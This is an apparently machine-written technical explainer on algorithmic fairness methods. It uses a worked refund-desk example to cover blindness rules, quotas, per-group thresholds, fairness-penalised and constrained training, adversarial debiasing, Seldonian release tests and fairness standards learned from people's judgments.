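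Designers need some test for deciding which inputs to delete, and an overall correlation with the group is a poor one. Suppose 1% of refund claims mention a particular parcel-forwarding firm, and 95% of those come from group B. The correlation between mentioning the firm and belonging to B is only about 0.09, yet for those customers the input gives the group away almost completely. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes looking at an input's most revealing value instead. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, flags an input if, for some value or range of values, the share of cases that belong to the group is at least

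T = kπ / (1 − π + kπ)

Here π is the group's share of all cases, and k is how many times as common the value must be inside the group as outside it. With two equal groups and k = 19, T is 95%, so the forwarding firm is just over the limit. A flat limit of 95% for every group would be simpler but very uneven. To reach it, a value would have to be about 614 times as common inside the group as outside for a group that makes up 3% of customers, but only 4.75 times as common for a group that makes up 80%.

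Choosing k is still a policy decision. Credit scores, for instance, differ between demographic groups, but lenders and their reviewers accept them as legitimate inputs. Deleting an input also removes the information it carried about the case, so Sharma suggests changing the input instead where possible. The length of a credit history can reveal that an applicant is old, so a lender could cap it at some number of years and keep the rest of the information. In Californian income data, the lowest levels of schooling reveal membership of one racial category. Deleting schooling lowers the model's AUC, a standard measure of how well it ranks cases, from 0.896 to 0.887. A trained correction to the input preserved between 51% and 89% of that difference at most of the settings tried, with weaker corrections preserving more. However, both the test and the correction deal with one input at a time, so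 they would still miss a browsing history.

Some American lenders apply blindness to their staff as well. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work on discrimination in lending, describes firms that keep group data from the people who build the models. At some firms the builders are not allowed to see the results of the discrimination tests, so they learn that they must change the model but not what is wrong with it. One firm gives them an automatic bias estimate but limits how often they can run it, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out the demographic data. These restrictions keep the builders blind to group data but make it harder for them to prevent discrimination, which most people would say is the purpose of the rule.

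### Setting a minimum share

A quota constrains results by guaranteeing each group a set share. The desk sorts each group's claims by score and pays from the top until the group has its share. This requires each customer's group and score, and either a batch of claims to sort or a running count, because a share is measured across many claims. The quota doesn't guarantee that the right people within each group are paid.

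To match A's approval rate of 60%, the refund desk has to pay 300 more of B's claims. If it chooses the highest-scoring claims left, it pays the whole 0.4 band, in which 120 claims are valid and 180 are not. It then approves 89.7% of B's valid claims, a higher rate than for A's valid claims. A softer quota might require B's approval rate to be at least four fifths of A's, or 48%. The desk would then make 180 extra payments instead of 300, and 108 of them would be for invalid claims.

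The shop could also comply by paying fewer of group A's claims. It assumes that paying a bogus claim is 1.5 times as bad as refusing a genuine one. On that assumption, paying B's 0.4 band is as bad as 150 wrongful refusals, while refusing all 300 of A's claims at 0.7 is only as bad as 75. A rule that requires only equal rates therefore gives the shop a reason to lower A's rate instead of raising B's, which a rule requiring it to pay at least 60% of B's claims does not.

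The malicious desk described earlier met its quota with B's weakest claims. Hardt and colleagues note that a desk can also approve weak claims without malice, when its model has seen few examples from a group and cannot tell that group's good cases from its bad ones. If the desk chose the extra 300 at random from B's unpaid claims, about 231 would be invalid instead of 180. The approval rate would meet the quota either way, but B's precision would be 50% instead of 58%.

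A rule requiring equal precision across groups can lead a bank to reject the applicants most likely to repay. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) work out what a profit-maximizing bank would do under such a rule if it gained 7 from each repaid loan and lost 3 on each default. In one simulated population, where one group is a tenth the size of the other, the most profitable common precision is 56%. That is lower than the smaller group's base rate, so even lending to everybody in that group would give too high a precision. To lower it while making as many loans as possible, the bank turns away the group's applicants who are most likely to repay. A second rule can prevent this by forbidding the bank from rejecting an applicant while lending to someone in the same group who is less likely to repay. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018)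 add that no general method can equalize precision starting from calibrated scores, although using a separate threshold for each group works for some well-behaved scores.

### A separate threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues' procedure starts from past cases with known outcomes. For each group, the designers calculate the share of deserving cases that each possible cut-off would approve. They choose one share for both groups, normally the one with the lowest expected loss for the decision-maker, and set each group's cut-off to produce it. The system then decides new cases using only their score and group. If the scores are fine-grained, a single cut-off for each group is enough to achieve equal opportunity.

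The refund table has only four scores, so a cut-off cannot fall where it is needed. To pay 82.8% of B's valid claims, as it does for A, the desk must pay about 93 more valid claims, all from the 0.4 band. It therefore pays about 77% of that band, chosen at random, which comes to 232 claims, about 139 of them invalid. Group A's results are the same under all three rules below, and the cost is again in wrongful refusals.

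| Group B under each rule | Blindness | Equal approval rates | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims paid | 300 | 600 | 532 |
| Valid claims paid | 230 (59.0%) | 350 (89.7%) | 323 (82.8%) |
| Invalid claims paid | 70 (11.5%) | 250 (41.0%) | 209 (34.3%) |
| Precision | 76.7% | 58.3% | 60.7% |
| Extra cost to the shop | 0 | 150 | 116 |

Equal opportunity costs the shop less than equal approval rates because it requires more approvals for B only until B's valid claims are approved at the same rate as the other group's. The shop makes the 139 invalid payments because its score cannot separate valid claims from invalid ones in the 0.4 band. Since the shop bears this cost, it has an incentive to improve its model, as Hardt and colleagues wanted.

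But picking the cheapest common share can lower a group's rate. On this table the cheapest share is 59%, which the shop reaches by refusing 197 of A's claims at 0.7, at a cost of 49 instead of 116. A designer who wants to help group B has to add a condition that no group's rate may fall.

Equalized odds requires lotteries in both groups. The cheapest solution pays 57% of A's claims that are 70% likely to be valid and 27% of B's claims that are 40% likely to be valid. Each group then has 67% of its valid claims and 19% of its invalid ones paid. But the desk refuses 129 of these claims from A while paying 80 of the less likely ones from B, which would be very hard to explain to a customer.

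Hardt and colleagues also compared the rules on about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The ranking is probably more likely than the exact percentages to hold for other lenders, because the lost profit depends on how well the score predicts default and how much the groups differ.

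The procedure guarantees only that average rates are equal in the population that supplied the past cases, and only if the recorded outcomes are right. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that it also assumes the true group is known for every case and ignores sampling error. Many organizations can only guess the group, for example from a surname or an address, and *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that decisions can be fair between the guessed groups and unfair between the real ones. Suppose the refund desk guesses right four times in five, whatever the claim. With the cut-offs above, it would pay 85% of A's valid claims and 78% of B's, so a gap between the groups would return.

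### Is a lottery among equal claims fair?

Under the equal-opportunity rule, two of B's customers with the same score can get different answers because of a random draw. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that such decisions should often involve chance. They rely on the philosopher John Broome, who defines a claim as a good that a person is owed for reasons of fairness. If two patients have an equal claim to one kidney, giving it to one outright ignores the other's claim, while a lottery at least gives both a chance. Broome thinks stronger claims should get better odds, but a slightly weaker claim should still get some chance.

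Jain and colleagues also argue that independent lotteries would spread mistakes among different people. If a score is wrong, a fixed cut-off makes the same mistake about the same person every time, and if many firms buy the same software, that person may be shut out everywhere. They cite a figure that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's hiring tools.

Neither argument fits the refund desk very well. Broome distinguishes claims from rights, which can't be outweighed or satisfied by a mere chance. A customer whose kettle arrived broken has a right to a refund, and the shop has the money to pay. The only uncertainty is which customers have that right. A claim scored 0.4 also has a 77% chance of a refund if it comes from group B and none if it comes from group A, which Broome's conditions rule out. A lottery in which each claim's chance equals its score would meet those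 conditions but fail equal opportunity.

A refund desk would do better to gather more evidence. Asking for a photo of the damage would settle many of the 500 claims in the 0.4 band. The case for a lottery is much stronger when the good is scarce and nobody can learn more about the applicants.

### Exceptions and old thresholds

Rules usually gain exceptions over time, and an exception that looks harmless can make the rule depend on the protected trait again. Cooper and Bousdira describe a company that lets employees work from home if they have recently taken parental leave, except for part-time employees who took it both before and after the birth. The rule never mentions sex, so it passes the test for blindness. However, the company requires women who give birth to take both periods of leave and does not allow part-time men to do so. The exception therefore applies to every part-time woman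 who has taken leave and to no man.

Facts that constrain one another can also cause false alarms. A machine might learn the bonus rule "male and met the goals, or female and met the goals", which depends only on the goals. A tester who switches off "male" without switching on "female" creates a person who cannot exist under the company's categories, sees the bonus disappear and wrongly reports discrimination. Cooper and Bousdira show that a correct blindness test takes a single query to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a combination of facts meeting a set of logical conditions, as long as the rule and the constraints can be written in logical form. Their own criterion, based on explanations, detects the home-working rule but takes far more computation in general. If no constraint connects the protected traits to the other inputs, the two tests agree and the blindness test is enough.

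A refund policy can gain exceptions in the same way. A shop might waive the cut-off for late parcels, then exclude foreign addresses from the waiver because customs checks cause delays. Most of the people excluded might belong to group B. An auditor can detect this by counting how many claims from each group fall under each exception.

Thresholds have a different problem: they go out of date without warning. Suppose the shop replaces the free-text message with a form, and B's claims start to score exactly as A's do. If nobody changes the rule, the desk goes on paying 77% of B's claims at 0.4. It now pays 93% of B's valid claims and 83% of A's, so the rule creates a gap of about ten points where a single cut-off would leave none. The software reports no error because it is applying the rule correctly. Only someone who regularly compares the groups on a sample of claims, including refused ones,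 would notice the gap.

### Legibility and rigidity

The main advantage of a written rule is that people outside the engineering team can challenge it. A customer who reads that the shop pays claims scoring 0.6 or more can ask why the threshold is not 0.5. An auditor can check a blindness rule by changing the forbidden field and seeing whether the decision changes, and can check a quota by counting payments. Checking a threshold for equal opportunity takes more work, because the auditor also has to establish which claims were valid.

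The interviews in *The Fair Lending Model* suggest that without a written figure, staff had to argue each time over how much performance to give up for a fairer model. Lenders often look for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well, but American regulators had not said how large a loss in performance a lender should accept. One interviewee had heard model builders insist that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Several interviewees wanted the regulator to set a number. The vagueness let a few firms adopt more ambitious policies than a rule would probably have required, but others used it to justify doing the minimum.

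Critics call fixed rules rigid, and the refund examples support them. A 60% quota applies even in a month when few of B's claims are valid. People can also start to treat meeting the rule as the goal, in place of fairness. Hardt and colleagues warn against taking their own criterion as proof of fairness, and they show why by constructing two situations with identical statistics on scores, groups and outcomes. In the first, the score profiles people by group, while in the second it uses only a relevant fact such as wealth. A rule based on those statistics has to treat both situations alike, although many people would want to correct only the first.

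Still, a trained model is also rigid between trainings, and nobody can see which of its numbers is out of date. A shop can change a cut-off in an afternoon once it knows the cut-off is wrong. But it is much less likely to discover that a blindness rule is failing if it applies the rule so strictly that it no longer records anyone's first language.

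## Training a model to be fair

A fixed rule applies to a model's inputs or to how the desk uses its scores. Engineers can also change the scores themselves by training the model so that unfair results count against it. The four main methods are a penalty in the loss, a limit on the gap between groups, a second model that tries to detect a person's group, and a reward for fair decisions.

### A penalty in the loss

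To train with a penalty, the software processes one batch of past claims at a time. It calculates the total loss on the batch, which is the prediction loss plus λ times the gap. It then works out whether a small increase in each adjustable number in the model would raise or lower the total, and moves the number slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each batch must include both groups. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) prove in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* that the direction is right on average if every batch contains a fixed number of randomly chosen cases from each group.

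The refund table shows what λ does. Each wrong decision adds one unit of loss, whether the desk pays an invalid claim or refuses a valid one. The gap is the difference between the shares of valid claims paid, 82.8% − 59.0%, or about 0.238.

The cheapest way to narrow the gap is to pay more of B's claims in the 0.4 band. Each extra payment is a new mistake with probability 0.6 and corrects a wrongful refusal with probability 0.4, so it adds 0.2 expected errors. It also narrows the gap by 0.4/390, because B has 390 valid claims. Closing the gap this way therefore costs

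0.2 ÷ (0.4/390) = 195 errors per unit of gap

With a penalty of λ × gap, training changes nothing if λ is below 195 and closes the whole gap if λ is above it. A shop that would accept a gap of ten points cannot get one by choosing λ. (At exactly 195, every gap from zero to 23.8 points gives the same total.)

A squared penalty, λ × gap², behaves differently because each further reduction in the gap lowers the penalty by less. Training narrows the gap until the next reduction would raise the rest of the loss by as much as it lowers the penalty, which happens when 2λ × gap = 195. The remaining gap is 97.5/λ, so the penalty has no effect until λ reaches about 410, and it never closes the gap completely.

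| λ | Gap left by λ × gap | Gap left by λ × gap² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.8 points | 23.8 points |
| 300 | 0 | 23.8 points |
| 975 | 0 | 10 points |
| 4,875 | 0 | 2 points |

(These values of λ are large because the loss counts errors over all 2,000 claims. With the average loss per claim, 195 becomes 0.0975.)

The calculation assumes that the model can tell B's claims from A's, because the file includes the customer's first language or because the wording reveals it. A model that had only the score would have to pay the claims in the 0.4 band in both groups. That would require a λ of about 589 and still leave a gap of 6.8 points.

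### Which group moves

Like a quota that requires only equal rates, the penalty doesn't specify which group's rate should change, so training changes the one that adds fewer expected errors. The desk could also narrow the gap by refusing some of A's claims in the 0.7 band. Each refusal adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 expected errors and narrows the gap by 0.7/580, or about 331 errors per unit of gap. Raising B's rate adds 195 errors per unit, so in this case the trained model raises B's rate.

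This result depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted. If paying an invalid claim is 1.5 times as bad as refusing a valid one, as the shop assumed when it set its threshold, raising B adds 487.5 weighted errors per unit of gap closed, while lowering A adds only 207. The same penalty now makes the model level down by refusing valid claims from A. The model switches from raising B to lowering A at a ratio of about 1.16, so a small change in the weights can change which group is adjusted. The result also depends on group size. If A had sent half as many claims, in the same proportions, lowering A would add 166 errors per unit of gap closed, and training would level down even with equal weights.

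Finocchiaro (2024), in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*, considers a population of two people, one from each group. The model minimises (1 − λ) times their average error plus λ times the difference in their treatment. Suppose the first person deserves the favourable decision with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. Without the fairness penalty (λ = 0), only the first gets it. Once λ passes 1/11, both do. If the probabilities are instead 0.6 and 0.2, the decision changes at the same λ, but both are refused. When the penalty is large enough to make their treatment equal, both get the favourable decision if their probabilities add up to more than one, and both are refused if they add up to less.

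Designers can write the penalty to block some of the easy ways a model could lower it. *FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) divides each group's rate by the overall rate, then measures how far the result is from 1. If a model halved every refund rate, from 60% and 30% to 30% and 15%, the absolute gap would halve, but the relative gap would stay the same. A model could still lower the penalty by reducing only group A's rate. A penalty on the worse-off group's loss would prevent this, because refusing A's claims does not reduce that loss.

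Finocchiaro shows that penalties on miscalibration and on any group's loss above a cap never change which decision is best, because the most accurate decisions already minimize them. These penalties can still help when a model is too simple to make the best decisions for every group.

### Setting a limit and searching for the price

With a penalty, the shop chooses the price of unfairness. Constrained training starts from the gap the shop will accept and searches for the price, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier. With one limit, the quantity to minimize is

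L = errors + m × (gap − limit)

where the algorithm raises the multiplier m while the gap is above the limit and lowers it when the gap is below.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn this search into a series of ordinary training runs. They describe it as a game in which one player picks a model and the other picks the multipliers. The following steps are a simplified version for the refund desk, with one limit set at zero.

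1. The software trains an ordinary model, which leaves a gap of 23.8 points in B's disfavour.
2. It measures the gap and raises m.
3. It converts m into a new cost for each past claim. Paying a valid claim from B earns a discount of m/390, and paying a valid claim from A incurs a surcharge of m/580.
4. It trains another ordinary model on the claims with their new costs, and goes back to step 2.

While m is below 195, the new costs change no decisions, so the gap remains and m keeps rising. At 195, the discount reaches 0.5, and paying a claim from B's 0.4 band costs 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, the same as refusing it. Just above 195, the next model pays every claim in the band. This raises B's rate to 89.7%, above A's, so m falls again. The search eventually keeps m close to 195, producing some models that pay the claims in the band and some that don't.

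The algorithm keeps all these models and picks one at random for each new claim. About 77% of the time, it picks a model that pays claims in B's 0.4 band, which equalizes the two rates. This is the same lottery that the threshold rule needed, with the same drawbacks. But it also makes intermediate targets possible. With a limit of ten points, the desk would pay about 45% of the claims in that band.

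A shop that doesn't want a lottery can use a second version of the method, which tries a grid of multipliers and keeps one model. On the refund table, that model must refund all of B's 0.4 band or none of it, though finer scores would allow a closer match. A grid is practical for two groups. With four groups, it would have three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation.

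The method treats the underlying learning algorithm as a black box, so an organization can keep its existing type of model. Like a penalty, it needs group data only during training. It can handle demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not calibration or equal precision, because those compare people grouped by the model's own scores or decisions. On four standard datasets, including the COMPAS records, it matched or beat the older methods it was compared with. One of these, Kamiran and Calders's reweighting scheme, sets its weights once and often left substantial disparity. Separate adjustments after training removed disparity as reliably as the method did, but sometimes with more errors.

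The guarantee is weaker for groups with few examples. The model's error is close to the lowest possible under the limit, and its fairness on new cases is close to the limit, but how close depends on the number of examples from each group. For most kinds of model, the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so a group with a hundredth as many examples has a margin ten times as wide.

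The method is available in Fairlearn, a free software package. According to Fairlearn's *Reductions* guide, the limit applies to the distance between each group's rate and the overall average. If one group gets a favourable decision 60% of the time, another 20%, and the average is 40%, each group is 20 points from the average, but the groups are 40 points apart. Fairlearn's version handles only yes-or-no decisions, so it would not suit a desk that chooses between a refund, a replacement and a refusal. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method to decisions with more than two outcomes.

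### Hiding the group from a second model

Adversarial training adds a second model, the adversary, that predicts a person's group from the first model's output. If its predictions are no more accurate with the output than without it, the adversary can't detect any information about the group in the output.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, show that the adversary's inputs and training data determine the fairness criterion. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the score, and for equalized odds it also receives the true outcome. For equal opportunity, it receives only the score and is trained only on people who deserve the favourable decision.

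At the refund desk, equal opportunity concerns only the 970 valid claims. Of these, 580 come from A, so an adversary that always guesses A is right 60% of the time. If it also sees the scores, it can guess A for scores of 0.7 and above and B for the rest, which is right for 640 claims, or 66%. Training is meant to remove the advantage that the scores give the adversary.

At each step the adversary's numbers change so as to improve its guesses, and the first model's numbers change according to

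change = g − (the part of g that lies along h) − αh

Here g is the direction that increases the prediction loss fastest, and h is the direction that increases the adversary's loss fastest. The software moves the model in the opposite direction to the result. Removing g's overlap with h prevents the model from improving its predictions in a way that also helps the adversary. The last term actively makes the adversary's task harder, and α sets how strongly.

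A small example in the same study shows how adversarial training differs from blindness. The model predicts an outcome from a group label r (0 or 1) and a noisy measurement u that tends to be higher in one group. Ordinary training gives both inputs a weight of about 0.7. Deleting r would not remove the group's influence, because u is a proxy for r. Adversarial training gives u a weight of 0.6 and r a weight of −0.6, so the model uses the group label to subtract the group's influence on the measurement.

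Zhang and colleagues then tried the method on Adult, a widely used set of American census records, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners the model missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Low earners the model wrongly predicted as high | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

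The model came close to equalized odds, and its accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the gap in missed high earners narrowed almost entirely because the model got worse for men, missing 222 more high-earning men and two fewer high-earning women. If the prediction decided who got a loan, this would be levelling down, and someone who looked only at the gap and the overall accuracy would not see it.

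The method is also difficult to run. Zhang and colleagues call it "touchy" because badly chosen settings soon make training break down. Their first attempts often ended nearer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, until they increased α steadily during training. They prove that training reaches the chosen criterion, but only under conditions that they say neural networks usually don't meet. The method also needs a capable adversary, because if the adversary can detect only linear relationships, training removes only those, and a stronger model might still recover the group from the scores.

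### A reward for fair decisions

The methods so far learn from a fixed set of past cases. In reinforcement learning, a system makes decisions one after another, often in a simulation, and receives a numerical reward after each. Training shifts its behaviour towards decisions that bring more reward over time. (Meta's system for housing ads, the subject of a later section, includes a controller trained in this way.)

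Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, define the fairness reward as minus the difference in treatment between groups or individuals, so zero is exactly fair and any difference makes the reward negative. Their software computes it over a sliding window of recent decisions, because comparing each new person with everyone before them would take too long. If the refund desk's window contains 100 claims from each group, and the desk paid 60 from A and 30 from B, the demographic parity reward is −0.30. If the desk then pays the next claim from B, and a refused claim from B drops out of the window, the reward rises to −0.29.

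As a result, the right decision on a claim can depend on the claims before it. After a week of few payments to B, paying a doubtful claim from B brings more reward than it would have a week earlier. The fairness shield described earlier also takes past claims into account, but it guarantees that its limit is met, while a reward only discourages unfair stretches.

Some criteria also need feedback that the system may never receive. Cimpean and colleagues simulate hiring and credit-card fraud detection. An employer can see how well the people it hired perform, but not how well the people it rejected would have performed. A card company learns whether the transactions it checks were fraudulent, and otherwise depends on random checks or customers' complaints. A refund desk likewise cannot calculate its equal opportunity reward unless it investigates some of the claims it refuses.

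Cimpean and colleagues think people can rarely say in advance how much performance they would give up for fairness. They therefore keep the rewards for performance and fairness separate and train a range of policies with different trade-offs for people to choose from. In both simulations, they found fairer policies with only a minor loss in performance. They also found that fairness between groups did not guarantee fairness between individuals, or vice versa.

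### Why a satisfied objective may not mean a fair model

The first problem is that training usually cannot use the real gap. Training adjusts the model in small steps, and moving a score from 0.41 to 0.42 changes no decision when the cut-off is 0.6. The real gap stays the same, so it doesn't show which adjustments would reduce it. Engineers therefore replace each yes-or-no decision with a value that changes smoothly, often the score itself.

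For valid claims on the refund table, this stand-in shows a gap of 14 points, while the decisions have a gap of 24. It can also show no gap when the decisions have one. Suppose all of A's valid claims score 0.61, while half of B's score 0.90 and half score 0.32. Both groups average 0.61, but the desk pays all of A's valid claims and only half of B's.

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, found something similar with real data. They used income records from Oklahoma and limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. The algorithm that best kept to this limit scored 0.096 on a measure of unequal favourable rates, where lower is fairer, compared with 0.095 for a model trained with no fairness term.

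Khatti and colleagues propose a remedy with two parts. The first is a stand-in that behaves much more like a real decision. It is a steep S-shaped curve that is near 0 for scores below the cut-off and near 1 for scores above it. For demographic parity, they prove that if every stand-in value is within γ of 0 or 1 and the stand-in gap is at most ε, the real gap on the same data is at most ε + γ. For example, if ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.03, the real gap is at most five percentage points. No such bound holds for the common stand-in that uses the raw distance from the cut-off, because a few extreme scores can offset many ordinary ones.

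The second part sets a hard limit on the stand-in instead of adding a penalty. Khatti and colleagues required one group's rate of favourable decisions to be at least a set fraction of the other's. With a gentle S-curve, the trained models fell well short of that fraction. When the researchers made the curve 50 times steeper, the models matched the required fraction almost exactly.

A model that meets its fairness target may still be a bad model. With a required fraction of 0.8, the model for the Adult records was 81.4% accurate. When Khatti and colleagues added a limit on a second fairness measure, accuracy fell to 75.7% (69% for men and 89% for women). In Zhang and colleagues' test records from the same dataset, a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be correct for 76% of people (70% of men and 89% of women). The similarity suggests that the model met both limits by giving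 hardly anyone the favourable prediction.

A better stand-in does not prevent overfitting. Kliachkin and colleagues also trained models on income records from Virginia, with five groups defined by marital status. A model trained with a penalty met the limit for every group on the training data, but on new data it eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people. Overfitting is a particular risk for small groups. If a shop's records include only 40 valid claims from a group, one claim changes that group's rate by 2.5 points, so the data are too coarse to check a two-point limit. *FIFA* (2022) introduces a training method for imbalanced data, which made fairness carry over better to new cases when combined with the reductions method.

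Choosing λ is also difficult. On the refund table, a λ of 300 closes the gap. If B's strongest unpaid claims scored 0.3 instead of 0.4, raising B would add 520 errors per unit of gap closed, and the same λ would leave the gap unchanged. On law school records, Khatti and colleagues found that a heavier penalty sometimes left a model less fair, because the training problem had become harder to solve. Kliachkin and colleagues had to run preliminary experiments to find a workable λ. They found the constrained methods less sensitive to their settings, but know of no algorithm guaranteed to solve this kind of constrained problem for neural networks.

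### Releasing a model only if it passes a test

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, accept that training may fail and add a check before anyone uses the model. They call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user defines a measure g that is positive when the model is unfair, and picks a tolerated risk δ, such as 5%. The algorithm must then satisfy

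P(g(model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over samples of data, so if the shop repeated the whole procedure on fresh samples of claims, it would get an unfair model at most 5% of the time. Users can write g as a formula. UMass' *AI Safety*, a guide by the same research group, gives the example of requiring that the false negative rates for men and women differ by at most 0.1.

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to train a candidate model that seems likely to pass the fairness test, and the other to calculate how unfair that model could plausibly be, allowing for chance. If this pessimistic figure is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

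Suppose the refund table is the part held back for the test, and a candidate pays 83% of valid claims in both groups. The observed gap is zero, but with 580 and 390 valid claims, chance could hide a real gap of about 4.1 points at the 95% level. The candidate passes if the limit is five points and fails if it is two. To pass at two points, the shop would need a test set of more than 8,000 claims, even with a perfect result. (This sum uses a standard approximation, and Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that depend on one "quasi-Seldonian".)

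Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on the entrance exams and later grades of 43,303 Brazilian students. Three ordinary methods predicted grades too high for men and too low for women, and the errors differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions kept the difference within 0.05 points. In a second test, the algorithms predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under each of five fairness criteria. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five. Fairlearn's method and another well-known one each failed at least one.

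A third experiment simulated diabetes treatment. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm often chose insulin doses that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could still improve the treatment with one to five months of data.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) points out that an algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would pass every safety test. The paper therefore also seeks an algorithm whose chance of finding a fair model, if one exists, approaches certainty as the amount of data grows.

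*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), which combines adversarial training with a Seldonian test, rules out training another candidate after a failure and testing it on the same held-back claims. Each unfair candidate has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, a team that tried 14 unfair candidates could have a 51% chance of approving at least one.

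*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) suggests returning to the existing decision method when the algorithm finds no solution. This is sensible for insulin doses, where the existing treatment is reasonably safe. But the existing refund desk rejects 41% of B's valid claims, so until the shop collected more data or accepted a wider limit, it would keep the unfairness it was trying to remove.

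## Learning a fairness standard from people's judgments

The training methods described so far start from a criterion written by a designer. A model can also infer the criterion from people's judgments of particular cases. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) argue for this approach in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* because people can recognize an unfair decision even though they often cannot define fairness.

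### Comparing two people

Jung and colleagues show a person two cases, A and B, and ask how they should be treated relative to each other. The person can answer that both must be treated the same, that A must be treated at least as well as B, that B must be treated at least as well as A, or that any difference is acceptable. Every answer except the last becomes a constraint on training.

Suppose two customers send the refund desk the same photo of a broken kettle, one with a fluent message and the other with a clumsy one. 60% of the judges say that the clumsy writer must have at least as high a chance of a refund. A candidate model gives the fluent writer a 90% chance and the clumsy writer 50%. The designers ignore differences up to a tolerance γ, here ten points, which leaves an excess of 30 points. They multiply this excess by the share of judges who wanted the constraint, so the pair's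 weighted excess is 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18. The training algorithm searches for the most accurate model whose average weighted excess over all the judged pairs stays within a second limit, η. The search resembles the reductions method, with a penalty for every constraint that the current model breaks.

Learning the standard from people's judgments avoids the need for an agreed measure of how similar two claims are, which has been an obstacle to individual fairness. But the fairness constraints only compare people, so a claims desk that refused everyone would satisfy them. Jung and colleagues rely on the accuracy goal to prevent that. They distinguish fairness from justice, citing the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly by hitting him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they were hitting everyone else too.

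In a small experiment, 43 undergraduates each saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS records and said which pairs should get equal treatment. They saw each defendant's age, sex, race and criminal history, but not whether the defendant reoffended. Together they set 1,432 constraints. For some students, training could remove much of the unfairness they perceived with little loss of accuracy, while for others the trade-off was no better than mixing the accurate model with random guesses. Even among students who set about 16 constraints each, the resulting models' error rates differed by up to eight percentage points.

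When Jung and colleagues pooled the constraints and allowed any of them to be broken during training, the model reached the lowest possible error while breaking the average constraint by about 25%. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the conflict with accuracy. Dropping those constraints for that reason would be a mistake, because "accuracy" here means predicting new arrests, and a student who distrusted the arrest records would have set exactly the constraints that conflict with it.

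### Comparing two systems

People can also judge whole systems. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) introduced a way to infer how much someone minds each kind of mistake from a series of choices between two models. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extended it to fairness. They assume that a person's view has this form, even if the person could never state it:

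cost = (1 − λ) × (weighted error rates) + λ × (weighted gaps between groups in those rates)

Here λ runs from 0 to 1. The software finds the unknown numbers in three steps.

1. **Error weights.** The person chooses between systems that treat both groups alike, so only the error rates matter. Suppose one desk refuses 20% of valid claims and pays 20% of invalid ones, while another refuses 10% and pays 35%. A manager who picks the second desk must think an extra point of wrongful refusals more than 1.5 times as bad as an extra point of wrongful payments. The next choice tests a different ratio, and the range of possible ratios keeps shrinking.
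2. **Gap weights.** The person makes similar choices between systems that treat the groups differently.
3. **The trade-off λ.** The person chooses between fewer mistakes and a smaller gap. Counting only wrongful refusals, the present refund desk refuses 17.2% of A's valid claims and 41.0% of B's, or 26.8% overall. A desk that refuses 30% in both groups adds 3.2 points of error and removes a gap of 23.8 points. Someone who prefers it must have λ × 23.8 greater than (1 − λ) × 3.2, which means a λ above about 0.12.

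*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test with real users, though it was on cancer diagnosis and left out the fairness part. Ten people chose between pairs of diagnostic systems until the software had fitted their weights, then answered 15 more questions. For nine of the ten, the fitted weights predicted more than 85% of the new answers. Nobody could say with full confidence how much worse a missed cancer was than a false alarm, which is a good reason to ask people for comparisons instead of a number. In the fitted weights, a missed cancer ranged from about two to about thirty times as bad as a false alarm. The study didn't compare the method with a simpler one, so a rough guess might have predicted the answers nearly as well.

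A more cautious approach uses people's answers only to choose among existing criteria. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), participants saw how two equally accurate algorithms had classified ten people and said which was more discriminatory. The researchers then looked for the existing criterion that best fitted each participant's choices.

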